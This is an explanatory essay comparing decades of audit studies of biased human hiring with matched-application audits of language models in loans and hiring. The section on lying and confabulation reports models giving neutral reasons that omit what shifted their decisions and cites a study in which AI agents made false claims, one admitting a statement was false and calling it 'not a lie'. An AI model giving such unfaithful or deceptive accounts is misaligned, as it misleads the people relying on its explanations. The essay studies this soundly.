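# Neutral reasons for biased decisions: what studies of people can tell us about language models

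## Causes, stated reasons and the comparison between people and models

People who decide partly by race, gender or religion often give reasons that mention none of these. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have studied this for decades, often in hiring. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also screen job applicants and assess loans, and researchers have found cases where the models' explanations similarly left out factors that had influenced their decisions.

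In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4, a model made by Anthropic, to act as a bank's loan officer and gave it two versions of a loan application. The versions differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model refused one and approved the other. In the refusal, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio (the share of income that goes to paying debts) as an insurmountable concern. In the approval, it wrote that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. The model did not give religion as a factor in either response.

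### The cause of a decision and the reason given for it

A high debt ratio is a good reason to refuse a loan, but it may not be why a lender refused a particular one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the distinction with a tax on sugary drinks. The tax may reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour, but this may not be the government's reason for passing it, or not the whole reason. The government may have acted partly because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. Sometimes an act is explained by something the person wouldn't cite as a reason at all. Jealousy explains why Othello kills Desdemona, but he sees her supposed infidelity as the reason to kill her.

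The religious sentence need not have been the only cause of the decision in the loan case. An applicant with no debts would presumably have got the money under either description, and an applicant with ruinous debts would presumably have been refused under both. But the sentence can explain why the two outcomes differed, while the debt ratio can't, because it was the same in both. So the model's reasons may be true and still leave out what changed the decision.

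A single explanation can't show whether group membership influenced a decision. The essay *Confabulation* imagines a hiring panel choosing between two applicants, Tim and Arya. The person recommending Tim explains that Tim is more confident and has more relevant experience. These are neutral reasons, meaning that they mention no group membership, and they would read the same whether or not Tim's gender had helped him. To find out whether it had, someone would have to run the selection again with the gender changed and everything else held fixed. This is the idea behind matched cases, which vary only the cue, the detail that signals group membership, to see whether the decision changes.

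Even then, one flipped pair proves little. A flipped pair is two versions of a case that differ only in the cue but get different decisions. Language models usually run with some randomness, so the same application submitted twice can get different answers. Human loan officers are not perfectly consistent either. Chance flips should fall about equally in both directions, so researchers count flips over many pairs and look for a surplus in one direction. Across 2,500 pairs, Arcuschin and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a surplus of roughly 92 flips.

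Suppose that 350 of the 2,500 pairs flipped, a share within the range the study reports for its experiments. About 221 flips would then favour the minority religion and 129 would go against it. If those 129 were due to chance, about as many of the 221 probably were too, so the religious sentence caused fewer than half of the 221. The count can show that religion affected the model's decisions on average, but not that it affected any particular decision, including the one in the pair described above. The model did cite religion as a factor in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

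The method also depends on how well the cases match. If rewriting a sentence about religion also makes the letter more formal, any change in the decision may be due to the formality. Some models in the same study did approve formally worded applications more often than casual ones.

In such experiments, "bias" means a systematic shift in decisions caused by some attribute of the input. Counting flips doesn't show whether the shift is unfair. One model in the study favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish. That would be sensible for a job dealing with Spanish-speaking customers, but one of the flips occurred for an IT job that did not require a second language, where the preference is harder to defend.

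### How a language model produces its reasons

A language model is a program that takes a text and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. A token is a word or part of a word. The program picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. The calculation uses billions of adjustable numbers. During training, an automatic procedure goes through an enormous quantity of mostly human writing and adjusts these numbers slightly, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

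A model with only this training is a base model. Given the opening of a loan officer's memo, it will continue the way such memos usually do, including the kinds of reasons loan officers write down. It has no settled character and can continue a bigoted forum thread about as fluently as a bank's equal-treatment policy.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant with particular manners and values. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, then reward it for answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer. Commercial assistants such as Claude Sonnet 4 have been through both pretraining and post-training, and could pick up human habits of explanation in either. During pretraining the model learns to predict text in which people justify themselves, and during post-training the raters may prefer answers that sound professional. But post-training can also make a model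 less like people, since developers commonly use it to discourage prejudice, so it is risky to assume that an assistant simply reproduces the habits in the text it learned from.

Many models write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model calculates each new token from the text so far, including this reasoning, so the reasoning can change the answer. But the calculation also uses the rest of the input, including a sentence about religion, and the written reasoning need not mention everything that shifted the probabilities. That sentence could affect whether "insurmountable" or "outweighed" comes after "debt-to-income ratio" without the word "religion" ever appearing in the reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore treat the chain of thought as one more output to check against behaviour, rather than as an authoritative account of what the model computed.

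The same caution applies to any self-explanation, meaning an account a model gives, before or after its answer, of why it answered as it did. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) goes further and holds that a model asked for an explanation produces statistically probable text without access to the causes it claims to describe. That may be too strong, because producing text one token at a time doesn't by itself rule out a model having some access to its own workings. Experiments can test whether models have such access.

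### Lying, omission, confabulation and rationalization

An explanation is faithful if it reports the factors that actually affected the decision. This standard doesn't depend on beliefs or intentions, so it applies equally well to a loan officer and a language model. But most ordinary words for unfaithful explanations imply something about what the speaker knew or meant, which makes people and models harder to compare in those terms.

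On the traditional definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a speaker lies by telling another person something the speaker believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. A loan officer who knows that religion decided the case and writes "I refused because of the debt ratio" is lying. If the officer writes only "the debt ratio is high", and it is, the statement is misleading but not a lie. In the encyclopedia's example, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex, Valentino, this week. She answers truthfully that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but doesn't mention that she had a date with him the night before.

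The difference matters for reading chains of thought, because much of what a model writes there consists of statements like "debt ratio is high". The model lists considerations and then gives a verdict, and it seldom writes that nothing else affected the decision.

Plain omission means leaving out a factor without saying anything false. The writer need not intend to mislead. For example, a form may have room for only one reason, or the writer may think a factor too minor to mention. On the traditional definition, an omission is never a lie, though some writers count withholding information in order to deceive as lying.

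Confabulation is a sincere but false account of why one did something. Clinicians use the word for the confident, coherent but untrue explanations that patients with certain brain lesions give of their own behaviour. Psychologists extended it to healthy people, especially after Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often misreport the causes of their choices. *Stranger than Fiction* distinguishes confabulation, which nobody does on purpose, from deceit, in which a person knowingly reports something untrue. Frank, a character in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias*, is a good example. He honestly believes that women and men are equally suited to careers, but he may still hire men over equally qualified women. If someone asked him why, he would probably cite experience and sincerely believe that it was the reason.

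Someone who rationalizes makes a judgment first, on other grounds, and then finds reasons to support it. *Rationalization, Belief, and Inference* describes a child who won't tidy a messy room and gives a sore knee or violin practice as an excuse, knowing that these are not the real reasons. Frank might also choose the male applicant first and find his reasons afterwards, but without knowing it. So a rationalization can be a lie or a confabulation, and we can know that someone rationalized without knowing which it was.

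Different evidence suggests lying, confabulation or an incomplete explanation. People were probably lying if they admitted the real motive in a private email, or if their stated reason changes as soon as they have nothing to lose by being honest. Confabulation is more likely if they stick to their account with nothing to gain from it and seem surprised by the record of their own decisions. If they readily agree, when asked, that religion played a part, their original explanation may only have been incomplete.

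The telling sign of rationalization is a standard that changes to fit the outcome, and in the loan pair the model assessed the same debt ratio in opposite ways. But the religious sentence may have influenced how the model assessed the ratio, and that assessment may then have led to the decision. This would be biased weighing, in which the reasons affect the decision, rather than a search for reasons after the fact. Asking the model for a decision before it writes any reasoning would help to distinguish these explanations. If the decision already differed between the two versions, the reasoning probably came too late to cause the difference.

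It is hard to establish what a model believes or intends. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute whether language models can deceive at all, because internal intent is so hard to establish. The closest equivalent to a private email is a chain of thought that reveals the deception. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of AI agents facing conflicts between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, reproduces one in which the agent first acknowledges that a statement is false and then concludes "it's not a lie". Nothing like that appears in the loan pair. In the same study, 28 of 100 agents made false claims when explicitly instructed to be honest, against 30 without that instruction. If a model keeps to its story after being told to be honest, that is therefore only weak evidence of sincerity.

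*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) excludes ordinary errors of fact or reasoning from deception and treats a contradiction alone as insufficient evidence, since a formatting error or unresolved reasoning can produce one. Asking the model afterwards isn't enough either, because, as *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out, its answer shows what it favours in response to the later question, which may not be what it "believed" when it gave the earlier answer. On that paper's account, researchers would have to show that the effect of misleading the reader helped to cause the output. In the loan case, they would have to show that the model cited the debt ratio because doing so would hide the role of religion.

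Some researchers avoid the problem by classifying outputs first and asking about goals later. The taxonomy in *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) classifies after-the-fact rationalizations as fabrication and skipped steps as omission, whether or not there is a goal behind them. The term "confabulation" is harder to apply to models because it requires a sincere speaker. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* describes only a "structural analog" in models, which seems about right because the explanation is plausible but disconnected from its causes, and it remains unclear whether anyone is being sincere. For the loan pair, "unfaithful" is the strongest word that the evidence supports, and even that depends on the 2,500 comparisons behind it.

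### Two questions about people and models

An auditor who hopes to catch discrimination by reading explanations may not care which of these words applies, since the explanation hides the cause in every case, but anyone trying to fix the problem should. The threat of exposure might deter a liar, but Frank would see nothing to correct because he thinks he has already told the truth.

The human research might be useful here. One question it raises is whether models reproduce the human pattern, in which a group cue shifts decisions and the stated reasons leave the cue out. A model can match one part of this pattern but not another. In the loan experiment, the model did not mention religion, which looks very human. But its decisions shifted in favour of minority faiths, and most people would expect a prejudiced lender to disfavour them.

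It is harder to know whether findings about people predict how models behave. Suppose employers choose more even-handedly when they know they will have to justify their choices. If models arrive at neutral reasons by a process like the human one, telling them that they will have to justify their decisions should have the same effect. If they have only learned what such reasons sound like, the warning could improve the explanation without changing the decision. Models also learn from text that includes the psychology literature, so a model that behaves like the subjects of a famous experiment may be repeating a published result. Predictions are therefore a better test of the comparison when they concern situations that the published studies don't describe.

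## Field experiments with matched applications to human employers

Researchers have measured how race and gender affect employers' decisions far more thoroughly than they have recorded the reasons employers give. The effect of race is hard to isolate by comparing the careers of real Black and white workers, because two workers who look alike in survey data may have looked quite different to the person hiring. An audit study avoids this problem by sending employers matched applications that differ only in a cue to race or gender and comparing the outcomes.

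Some audit studies send trained testers to apply in person. The testers usually know what the study is about, and a tester who expects discrimination may behave differently in front of employers. Correspondence studies use only written applications, so the same résumé can carry a Black-sounding name for one employer and a white-sounding name for another. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues later applied this design to language models in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*.

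### Building and sending the résumés

Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) describes the best-known correspondence study, which they ran in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They took real résumés from two job websites, removed the names and contact details, and sorted them into a better and a worse group. They then widened the difference by adding items such as honours, certificates and foreign languages to the better résumés. They used Boston résumés in Chicago and Chicago résumés in Boston, replacing the schools and employers with local ones, so that the fictitious applicants would not resemble the real ones too closely.

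They chose first names from Massachusetts birth records of the late 1970s that were far more common among Black babies than white ones, or the reverse. Then they asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the birth records but which many people did not associate with Black people.

For most job advertisements, the researchers picked four suitable résumés, two better and two worse, and randomly gave one of each quality a Black name. Each applicant's phone number led to a voicemail box, and a callback meant a phone message or email inviting the applicant to an interview. Random assignment spreads any chance matches between résumés and employers evenly over the two sets of names.

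Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements. Résumés with white names got callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black names, so the callback rate was about 50% higher for white names. They estimated that having a white name increased callbacks by the same amount as eight extra years of experience.

The two groups did equally well at 88% of the advertisements, nearly always because nobody got a call. White applicants did better at 111 advertisements and Black applicants at 46. As with the loan pairs, this difference shows an effect overall but not at any particular advertisement.

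### How discrimination differs between firms

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent at most four résumés for each advertisement, so they could say little about any one employer. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), instead applied for entry-level jobs at 108 large firms, aiming for 125 jobs per firm, each in a different county. They sent 83,643 applications, up to eight for each job, in pairs with one Black name and one white name. Employers contacted 25.1% of the white applicants and 23.0% of the Black applicants within 30 days, a gap of 2.1 percentage points after adjustment for other details of the applications.

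Most firms showed a mild preference for white names, but a few showed a very strong one. Kline and colleagues estimate that the most discriminatory fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. They identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, using a statistical threshold at which they expected at most about one of the 23 to be a false positive.

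The average was even more misleading for gender. Some firms favoured men and others favoured women, and these gaps varied more between firms than the racial gaps did. But men and women were equally likely to hear back overall, so a study that reported only the average would have found no gender discrimination.

Industry explained about half of the variation between firms, while geography explained little. Firms that contacted applicants from a few central phone numbers had much smaller racial gaps, which suggests that how a company organises its hiring matters, as well as the attitudes of the people doing it.

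### Averages across studies and over time

Kline and colleagues cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Lincoln Quillian and others, which found that white applicants in recent US correspondence studies typically got 36% more callbacks than Black applicants. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compares language models with human benchmarks from past correspondence studies. In those benchmarks, Black applicants got 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants, disabled applicants got 41% fewer than applicants without a disability, and women got 4% more than men.

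The two figures for race are further apart than they look because they use different baselines. If white applicants get 36% more callbacks, Black applicants get about 26% fewer, compared with 32% fewer in the other figure. By either figure, the penalty is between a quarter and a third of callbacks.

According to Wang and colleagues, decades of correspondence studies show no noticeable decline in discrimination by race or disability, while discrimination against women has turned into the slight advantage described above. That advantage is an average, and gender gaps varied greatly between firms in the 108-company study, so a woman may still face discrimination from a particular employer.

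Kline and colleagues offer explanations other than a fall in racial discrimination for the small gap in the 108-company study, where white applicants got only 9% more contacts. Very large firms may discriminate less than small ones. Their applicants also heard back unusually often, which makes a given gap in percentage points smaller in relative terms. A two-point gap is a third of the callback rate for Black applicants if that rate is 6%, but less than a tenth if it is 23%. Other recent studies that they cite found gaps of 2.4 and 2.6 points, which were larger relative to those studies' lower callback rates.

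Racial gaps in callback rates can also change quickly. Brandon, Holz and colleagues sent nearly 35,000 applications for low-wage jobs before and after US states announced increases in their minimum wage. Before the announcements, applicants with distinctively Black names were 19% less likely to get a callback. Afterwards, the gap shrank by about 80%. A fixed reluctance to hire Black workers wouldn't easily explain a change of that size.

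### Objections to the method

A name can suggest social class as well as race. In the birth records that Bertrand and Mullainathan used, about 92% of mothers who gave their daughters one of the study's white names had finished high school, against 61% for the Black names, so employers might have been reacting to class. If they were, names associated with better-educated mothers should have done better within each race, and they didn't. Among the Black women's names, Aisha got the fewest callbacks, although 77% of the mothers who chose it had finished high school, while Latonya got some of the most, with 31%. This was a weak test, because there were only about 200 résumés for each woman's name and 70 for each man's. Kline and colleagues, with far more applications, also found no clear differences between first names of the same race and gender.

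That doesn't fully answer the objection, because an employer might associate every distinctively Black name with the same low social class. In-person audits help more here, since employers can see a tester's race whatever his name is.

Another criticism is that these experiments measure callbacks rather than hiring. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that they can't convert their results into gaps in hiring or pay, though someone who never gets an interview will rarely get the job. Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019), in *Incentivized Resume Rating*, add that firms may avoid pursuing candidates who seem unlikely to accept an offer. An employer might then pass over a strong Black applicant because it assumes better firms are competing for her. If this were the main cause of the racial gap in callbacks, the gap should shrink or reverse among better jobs, but Bertrand and Mullainathan found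 no sign of that.

The economist James Heckman argued that careful matching may exaggerate discrimination. If two applicants are otherwise equal, an employer who cares only slightly about race may use it to break the tie, although race would seldom matter among real applicants. This objection is serious when the employer can choose only one person. It is weaker for callbacks, because employers typically interview six to eight people for an entry-level job and could invite both applicants.

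Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a harder problem with qualities that a résumé doesn't show. Suppose an employer wants people who would score at least 100 on some measure of performance, and a résumé suggests a score of about 90. The employer expects applicants from one group to score between 70 and 110, and applicants from another to score between 85 and 95. Both groups average 90, but only the more varied group includes anyone who might reach 100. If the résumé suggests 105 instead, the employer would favor the less varied group, because everyone in it would score at least 100. So the size and even the direction of a measured gap can depend on how good the researchers made their résumés.

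The employer in this example does treat the two groups differently, so an audit would be right to report that the cue mattered. But the audit could still mislead about which group the employer thinks is better on average. The Boston and Chicago results allow a rough check. Callbacks were rare, which suggests that most résumés fell below the bar for a callback. If so, unequal variation could produce a white advantage only if employers expected white applicants to vary more. A better résumé should then have helped Black applicants proportionally more, because members of a tightly bunched group cross the bar almost together. Instead, better résumés raised callbacks by 27% for white applicants and only 8% for Black applicants. The estimates are imprecise, and the check assumes that employers valued the same improvements equally in both groups, but the result counts against the objection.

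### Dislike and guesswork

Economists usually explain discrimination in one of two ways. In taste-based discrimination, a theory Gary Becker developed in the 1950s, employers will give up some profit to avoid a group that they, their customers or their staff dislike dealing with. In statistical discrimination, employers use group membership to guess at qualities they can't observe, such as reliability. They may do this without disliking anyone, and their guesses may be wrong.

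An employer who rejects Black applicants out of dislike and cites "reliability" gives a reason that played no part in the decision. An employer who practices statistical discrimination does reject the applicant over doubts about reliability, but bases those doubts on the applicant's race. The explanation sounds the same in both cases, and US law generally forbids both kinds of treatment.

Neither theory fits all the results. Kline and colleagues found smaller racial gaps at more profitable firms, as Becker's theory predicts, and larger gaps in industries where workers deal with people more, as customer prejudice would produce. Bertrand and Mullainathan, however, found about the same gap in every occupation they studied. They also found that better résumés helped Black applicants less than white applicants, which is hard to reconcile with either theory. A prejudiced employer loses more by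 rejecting a stronger applicant, so the gap should narrow as résumés improve. It should also narrow if employers are using race to guess at productivity, because a better résumé gives them stronger evidence to use instead.

Some economists suggest that employers trust the same credentials less when they come from Black applicants. Bertrand and Mullainathan doubt this, since an employer could easily check many of the credentials they put on the résumés, such as a software certificate. They propose instead that busy employers may stop reading when they see a Black name. If that is right, an employer who later cited the applicant's experience could not be giving the real reason for the decision, because the employer never read that part of the résumé.

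*Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which discrimination increases with the share of a hiring decision that rests on subjective rather than verifiable assessment. Vague reasons such as "fit" are also hardest to check in the subjective part of the decision.

Callbacks alone can't settle which theory is right, because they show what employers did but not why. Pager and Karafin (2009), in *Bayesian Bigot?*, therefore interviewed 55 New York hiring managers. Asked why Black men have trouble finding work, 60% mainly blamed the men's own shortcomings, including their work ethic and attitude. A statistical discriminator would act on beliefs like these, but the interviews couldn't establish whether the beliefs were accurate or whether the managers had acted on them.

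### What employers say and what they do

Employers' general statements are a poor guide to how they hire. In Boston and Chicago, employers who advertised themselves as equal opportunity employers treated Black applicants no better than other employers did. Conversely, *Discrimination in a Low-Wage Labor Market* (Pager, Western and Bonikowski, 2009) cites survey research in which employers who openly criticised Black workers' skills were two to four times more likely to hire a Black worker.

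In 2005, Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian directly compared what employers did with what they said, using an audit that Pager had run in Milwaukee. In the audit, pairs of testers, young men of the same race, had applied in person to 350 employers, with one of each pair posing as someone with a drug conviction. Some months later, interviewers telephoned the same employers and described a similar applicant, a 23-year-old called Chad who had just served a year in prison for a drug crime. They described Chad as white to employers who had met the white testers and as Black to those who had met the Black testers.

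About 62% of the employers who took part said they would be somewhat or very likely to hire Chad. Princeton University's *Employers not as open to hiring ex-cons as they claim* reports that his race made no difference to their answers. But in the audit, employers had called back 17% of the white testers with a record and 5% of the Black ones.

The contrast between 62% and 17% exaggerates how far employers' actions departed from what they said. Even white testers with no record got callbacks only 34% of the time, so an employer could honestly be willing to hire someone like Chad and still prefer another applicant that week. The racial difference is harder to reconcile with what employers said, but that comparison is also imperfect because, as Pager's *The mark of a criminal record* explains, the white and Black testers applied to separate sets of jobs.

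Pager and Quillian also reported that employers who said they were willing to hire Chad were no more likely than the others to have called back a tester with a record. Other researchers have often cited this finding as proof that people's words don't predict their actions. Brauer, Day and Hammond, in *Do Employers “Walk the Talk” After All?*, reanalysed the published figures and found that they didn't support such a strong conclusion. Only 156 employers had usable data from both the audit and the survey, and only 11 of those had called back the tester with a record. With so few callbacks, the study could easily have missed even a strong link between what employers said and what they did.

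The survey asked employers to predict how they would treat an imaginary applicant, not to explain how they had treated a real one. The best field evidence on such explanations comes from the New York audit that Pager and colleagues ran in 2004. They sent teams of three young men, one white, one Latino and one Black, to apply in person for 340 entry-level jobs. They had chosen the men from more than 300 candidates for their similar looks, manner and verbal skills, and gave them equivalent résumés. In one team, where none of the men had a criminal record, employers gave the white tester a callback or job offer 31.0% of the time, the Latino tester 25.2% and the Black tester 15.2%. In the other team, the white tester presented himself as just out of prison and still did at least as well as his partners, who had clean records.

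The testers also wrote down what employers told them, so the researchers could compare the reasons given to three matched applicants. When the team applied for one sales job, the employer told Joe, who is Black, that he needed a couple of years of experience. The employer worried aloud that Josue, who is Latino, couldn't do the work, and told Kevin, who is white, "There is absolutely nothing here that qualifies you for this position." Then he offered the job to Josue and Kevin. Joe did lack experience, and he might have left thinking the decision was fair, but Josue and Kevin lacked experience too.

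In another case, a moving company judged similar experience differently. It turned Joe away, saying it wanted someone with moving experience, although he had told the employer about his job as a stockperson at a moving-truck company. Josue was told much the same. Simon, the white tester, had worked for a storage company, and the employer decided that this "has a little to do with moving" and asked him to come in the next day.

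Pager and colleagues found 11 cases of this pattern, which they call "shifting standards". It is the closest human counterpart to the two readings of the debt ratio in the loan pair. Like the loan pair, the testers' notes are consistent with either biased weighing or an excuse found afterwards.

The 11 cases are a small and selective sample. In at least half of all the applications, testers had little or no personal contact with the person deciding, so there was no conversation to record. The testers knew the purpose of the study, which could have influenced their notes, and a job might sometimes have been filled between one visit and the next. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. In the team without criminal records, only the white tester got a positive response at 15 employers, while the Black tester succeeded where a partner did not in just one case.

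Employers gave the reasons in the notes to the applicants themselves, who were probably the people most likely to complain, and they might have told a colleague something else. At one warehouse, a woman told all three testers that there would be no interviews that day and sent them away. She then called them back, told the Black tester that he could go, and hired the other two. According to Simon, she said she had told the other applicants that the two only needed to sign something, so that nobody would know she was hiring them. She knowingly gave a false account, but she never said why she had sent the Black tester home.

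## Matched applications sent to language models

An employer who received the same résumé twice under different names would probably notice, so the human studies had to compare averages across résumés that were only similar. A language model normally retains no information between conversations, so researchers can submit an application under a Black name in one conversation and the identical application under a white name in another.

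In 2024, Gaebler and colleagues tested language models with matched versions of real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, which they obtained through a public records request. They took 801 applications that included a résumé and a recorded interview, and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. Eight models then rated the candidates' suitability from 1 to 5.

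On average, the models rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the only model the researchers retested, still favoured the same groups when they replaced the original, racially diverse district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. This suggests that it wasn't simply favouring teachers who resembled the pupils.

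### The log discrimination ratio

Wang and colleagues tested 29 models on 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidate profiles from public labour-market data. They made eight résumés from each profile, one for each combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not. Each résumé stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status in a short block of personal information, but gave no name. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates.

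The two candidates in a pair always came from different profiles, so one might have more experience and the other better grades. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the qualifications, the researchers fitted this equation to the choices between a candidate *i* and a candidate *j*:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{choose } i)}{P(\text{choose } j)} = \beta_{\text{female}}\Delta_{\text{female}} + \beta_{\text{Black}}\Delta_{\text{Black}} + \beta_{\text{disabled}}\Delta_{\text{disabled}} + \text{(qualifications and order)}$$

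Each Δ is 1 if only candidate *i* belongs to the group, −1 if only candidate *j* does, and 0 otherwise. If the two candidates differ only in race, all the other terms are zero. The β for race is then the log discrimination ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the rate at which the model chooses the Black candidate to the rate at which it chooses the white one. A positive value means an advantage for the group, and a negative value a penalty.

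Across the 20 post-trained models, the average log discrimination ratio for Black candidates was 0.088, which means the models chose Black candidates about 9% more often than otherwise identical white ones (e^0.088 ≈ 1.09). In 1,000 choices between the two, that would be about 522 Black candidates and 478 white ones.

The table gives the study's estimates as percentages. The last two columns come from ten base models matched with their post-trained versions.

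| Group | Human employers | All 20 post-trained models | Base versions, ten pairs | Post-trained versions, ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | +4% | +13% | +3% | +13% |
| Black compared with white candidates | −32% | +9% | +2% | +10% |
| Disabled compared with non-disabled candidates | −41% | −6% | −3% | −8% |

Every post-trained model favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates, whereas people in such studies usually favour white candidates. Models differed in how they treated disability. On average they penalised it, but much less than employers do.

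The direction of these differences is more reliable than their size. Employers in the human experiments could call back both applicants or neither, while the models had to choose one. Employers also usually had to infer race from a name, while the models were given it in a labelled field. The human benchmark for race comes from a meta-analysis covering 169 experiments and is one of several the researchers could have used. In Kline and colleagues' study of large US firms, the log discrimination ratio was about −0.09. Against that benchmark, the models' preference for Black candidates is about as strong as the employers' preference for white ones.

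### What post-training changed

The two models in each pair share the same pretraining, so any consistent difference between them should come from post-training. After post-training, the advantages for women and Black candidates were about five times as large on the log scale, and the disability penalty was two and a half times as large. The base versions slightly favoured Black candidates, whereas they should have penalised them if models simply inherited employers' racial preferences from human text.

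However, qualifications explained almost none of the base models' choices, so those choices may be weak evidence of what the models learned from the pretraining text. Post-training made qualifications count for roughly three to five times as much, and the labels may have gained influence partly because the models had started to respond to the résumés at all.

One way to allow for this is to convert the effect of each label into years of education, using the study's own estimates. Being a woman was worth about 1.2 extra years of education in the base models and 1.3 after post-training. For Black candidates, the figure rose from 0.9 to 1.0. The disability penalty fell from 1.6 years to 0.9. Measured against grades instead, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew by 40 to 50%, while the disability penalty still shrank. Much of the "amplification" in the study's title is therefore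 a stronger response to everything in the application. Even so, the post-trained models did turn down disabled applicants more often.

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the asymmetry in the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in the study whose data is fully public. Among 110,295 post-training examples about safety, 4.6% mentioned disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. Examples that argued for a group's equal standing were 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race. Models may therefore have learned to favour the groups defended most often in their training examples. But the researchers compared only three groups in one model family, and they didn't retrain a model on more examples about disability to see whether the penalty disappeared.

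The post-trained models also weighted skills more heavily for Black candidates than for white ones. For men without a disability, an increase of one standard deviation in general skills raised the log odds of selection by 0.31 if they were Black and 0.19 if they were white. In Boston and Chicago, by contrast, better résumés had helped Black applicants less than white ones.

When a résumé showed no work experience, and so gave no evidence of general skills, the advantage for women shrank and the penalty for disabled candidates grew. This resembles statistical discrimination by employers, although the overall result differs from that in studies of people.

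### A closer copy of the human experiments

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, followed Kline and colleagues' design more closely. They used names from the earlier audits of human employers and 6,007 real entry-level job postings, chosen to resemble the mix of firms in Kline and colleagues' study. For each posting they created four pairs of applicants who were identical except for their names. They showed each of fourteen models one applicant at a time and asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone screen.

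Only GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured white names, by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results, for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, were no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing so many models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most of the later models favoured women.

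GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap of about two percentage points is almost the same as the one Kline and colleagues found among employers, but the resemblance is partly accidental. The model accepted about 91% of all applicants, so the gap was small relative to the chance of a callback. It was larger relative to the chance of rejection, which was about 10% for Black names and 8% for white names.

A model can also be very sensitive to names even when its average racial gap is small. GPT-oss-120b, one of the four models with no clear racial preference, gave the two applicants different answers in 2,803 of 24,024 pairs, or nearly 12%. It favored the white name in 1,382 of these and the Black name in 1,421. The researchers had switched off randomness in the models' answers, so chance probably explains few of these differences. Perhaps particular names mattered for reasons unrelated to race, or the model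 favored white applicants for some jobs and Black applicants for others. Comparing pairs of white names would show how often a different name changes the decision when race stays the same.

### Why the audits disagree

Gao and colleagues suggest that newer post-training methods reversed the racial gap. This fits the comparison of base and post-trained models, but their only evidence for the older generation is GPT-3.5. That model had favoured minority candidates in the Texas study, so a model's age can't be the whole explanation, although the two teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5.

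The task may also matter. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that models of the time tended to favour white applicants and treated Hispanic names worst. But those models were writing emails to tell applicants whether they had got the job, rather than scoring applications.

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) tested whether gender bias changes when a model rates candidates one at a time instead of comparing them. He gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 professions, presenting each pair twice, with the male and female names swapped the second time. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. This preference disappeared when he replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and balanced the labels across genders. It almost disappeared when he kept the names but had the models rate each CV separately from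 1 to 10.

A model that rates two similar CVs separately can give both an 8, but if it has to choose one, something else must break the tie. This is Heckman's objection to closely matched applicants. The tie-breaker can be as trivial as the order of the candidates. The models in Rozado's study chose whichever candidate came first 63.5% of the time, though order had no clear effect in Wang and colleagues' study, where the candidates' qualifications differed. Rating candidates separately doesn't guarantee equal treatment either, since Gaebler and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both found gaps between groups with that method.

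The preference for women also depends on whether the outcome is welcome. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), 20 models chose women 56.4% of the time for benefits such as promotions, loans and university places. For layoffs, evictions and other unwelcome outcomes, they chose women 48.7% of the time. If the models simply judged women more capable, we would expect them to choose men for layoffs much more often. Race made very little difference for either kind of outcome.

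The favoured groups were different in Singapore. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) left out names and demographic labels. They took 100 résumés and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. One version might list Mandarin, and another might mention volunteering at a mosque. Eighteen models compared each version with the same résumé without these details, and also scored every version separately out of 100.

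Chinese men ranked highest in both the direct comparisons and the separate scores, and Caucasian candidates also did well. Indian candidates did worst in the comparisons, and Malay women did worst in the scores. The rankings make the differences look larger than they were. In the direct comparisons, the win rates of the best and worst groups were typically about 6.5 percentage points apart.

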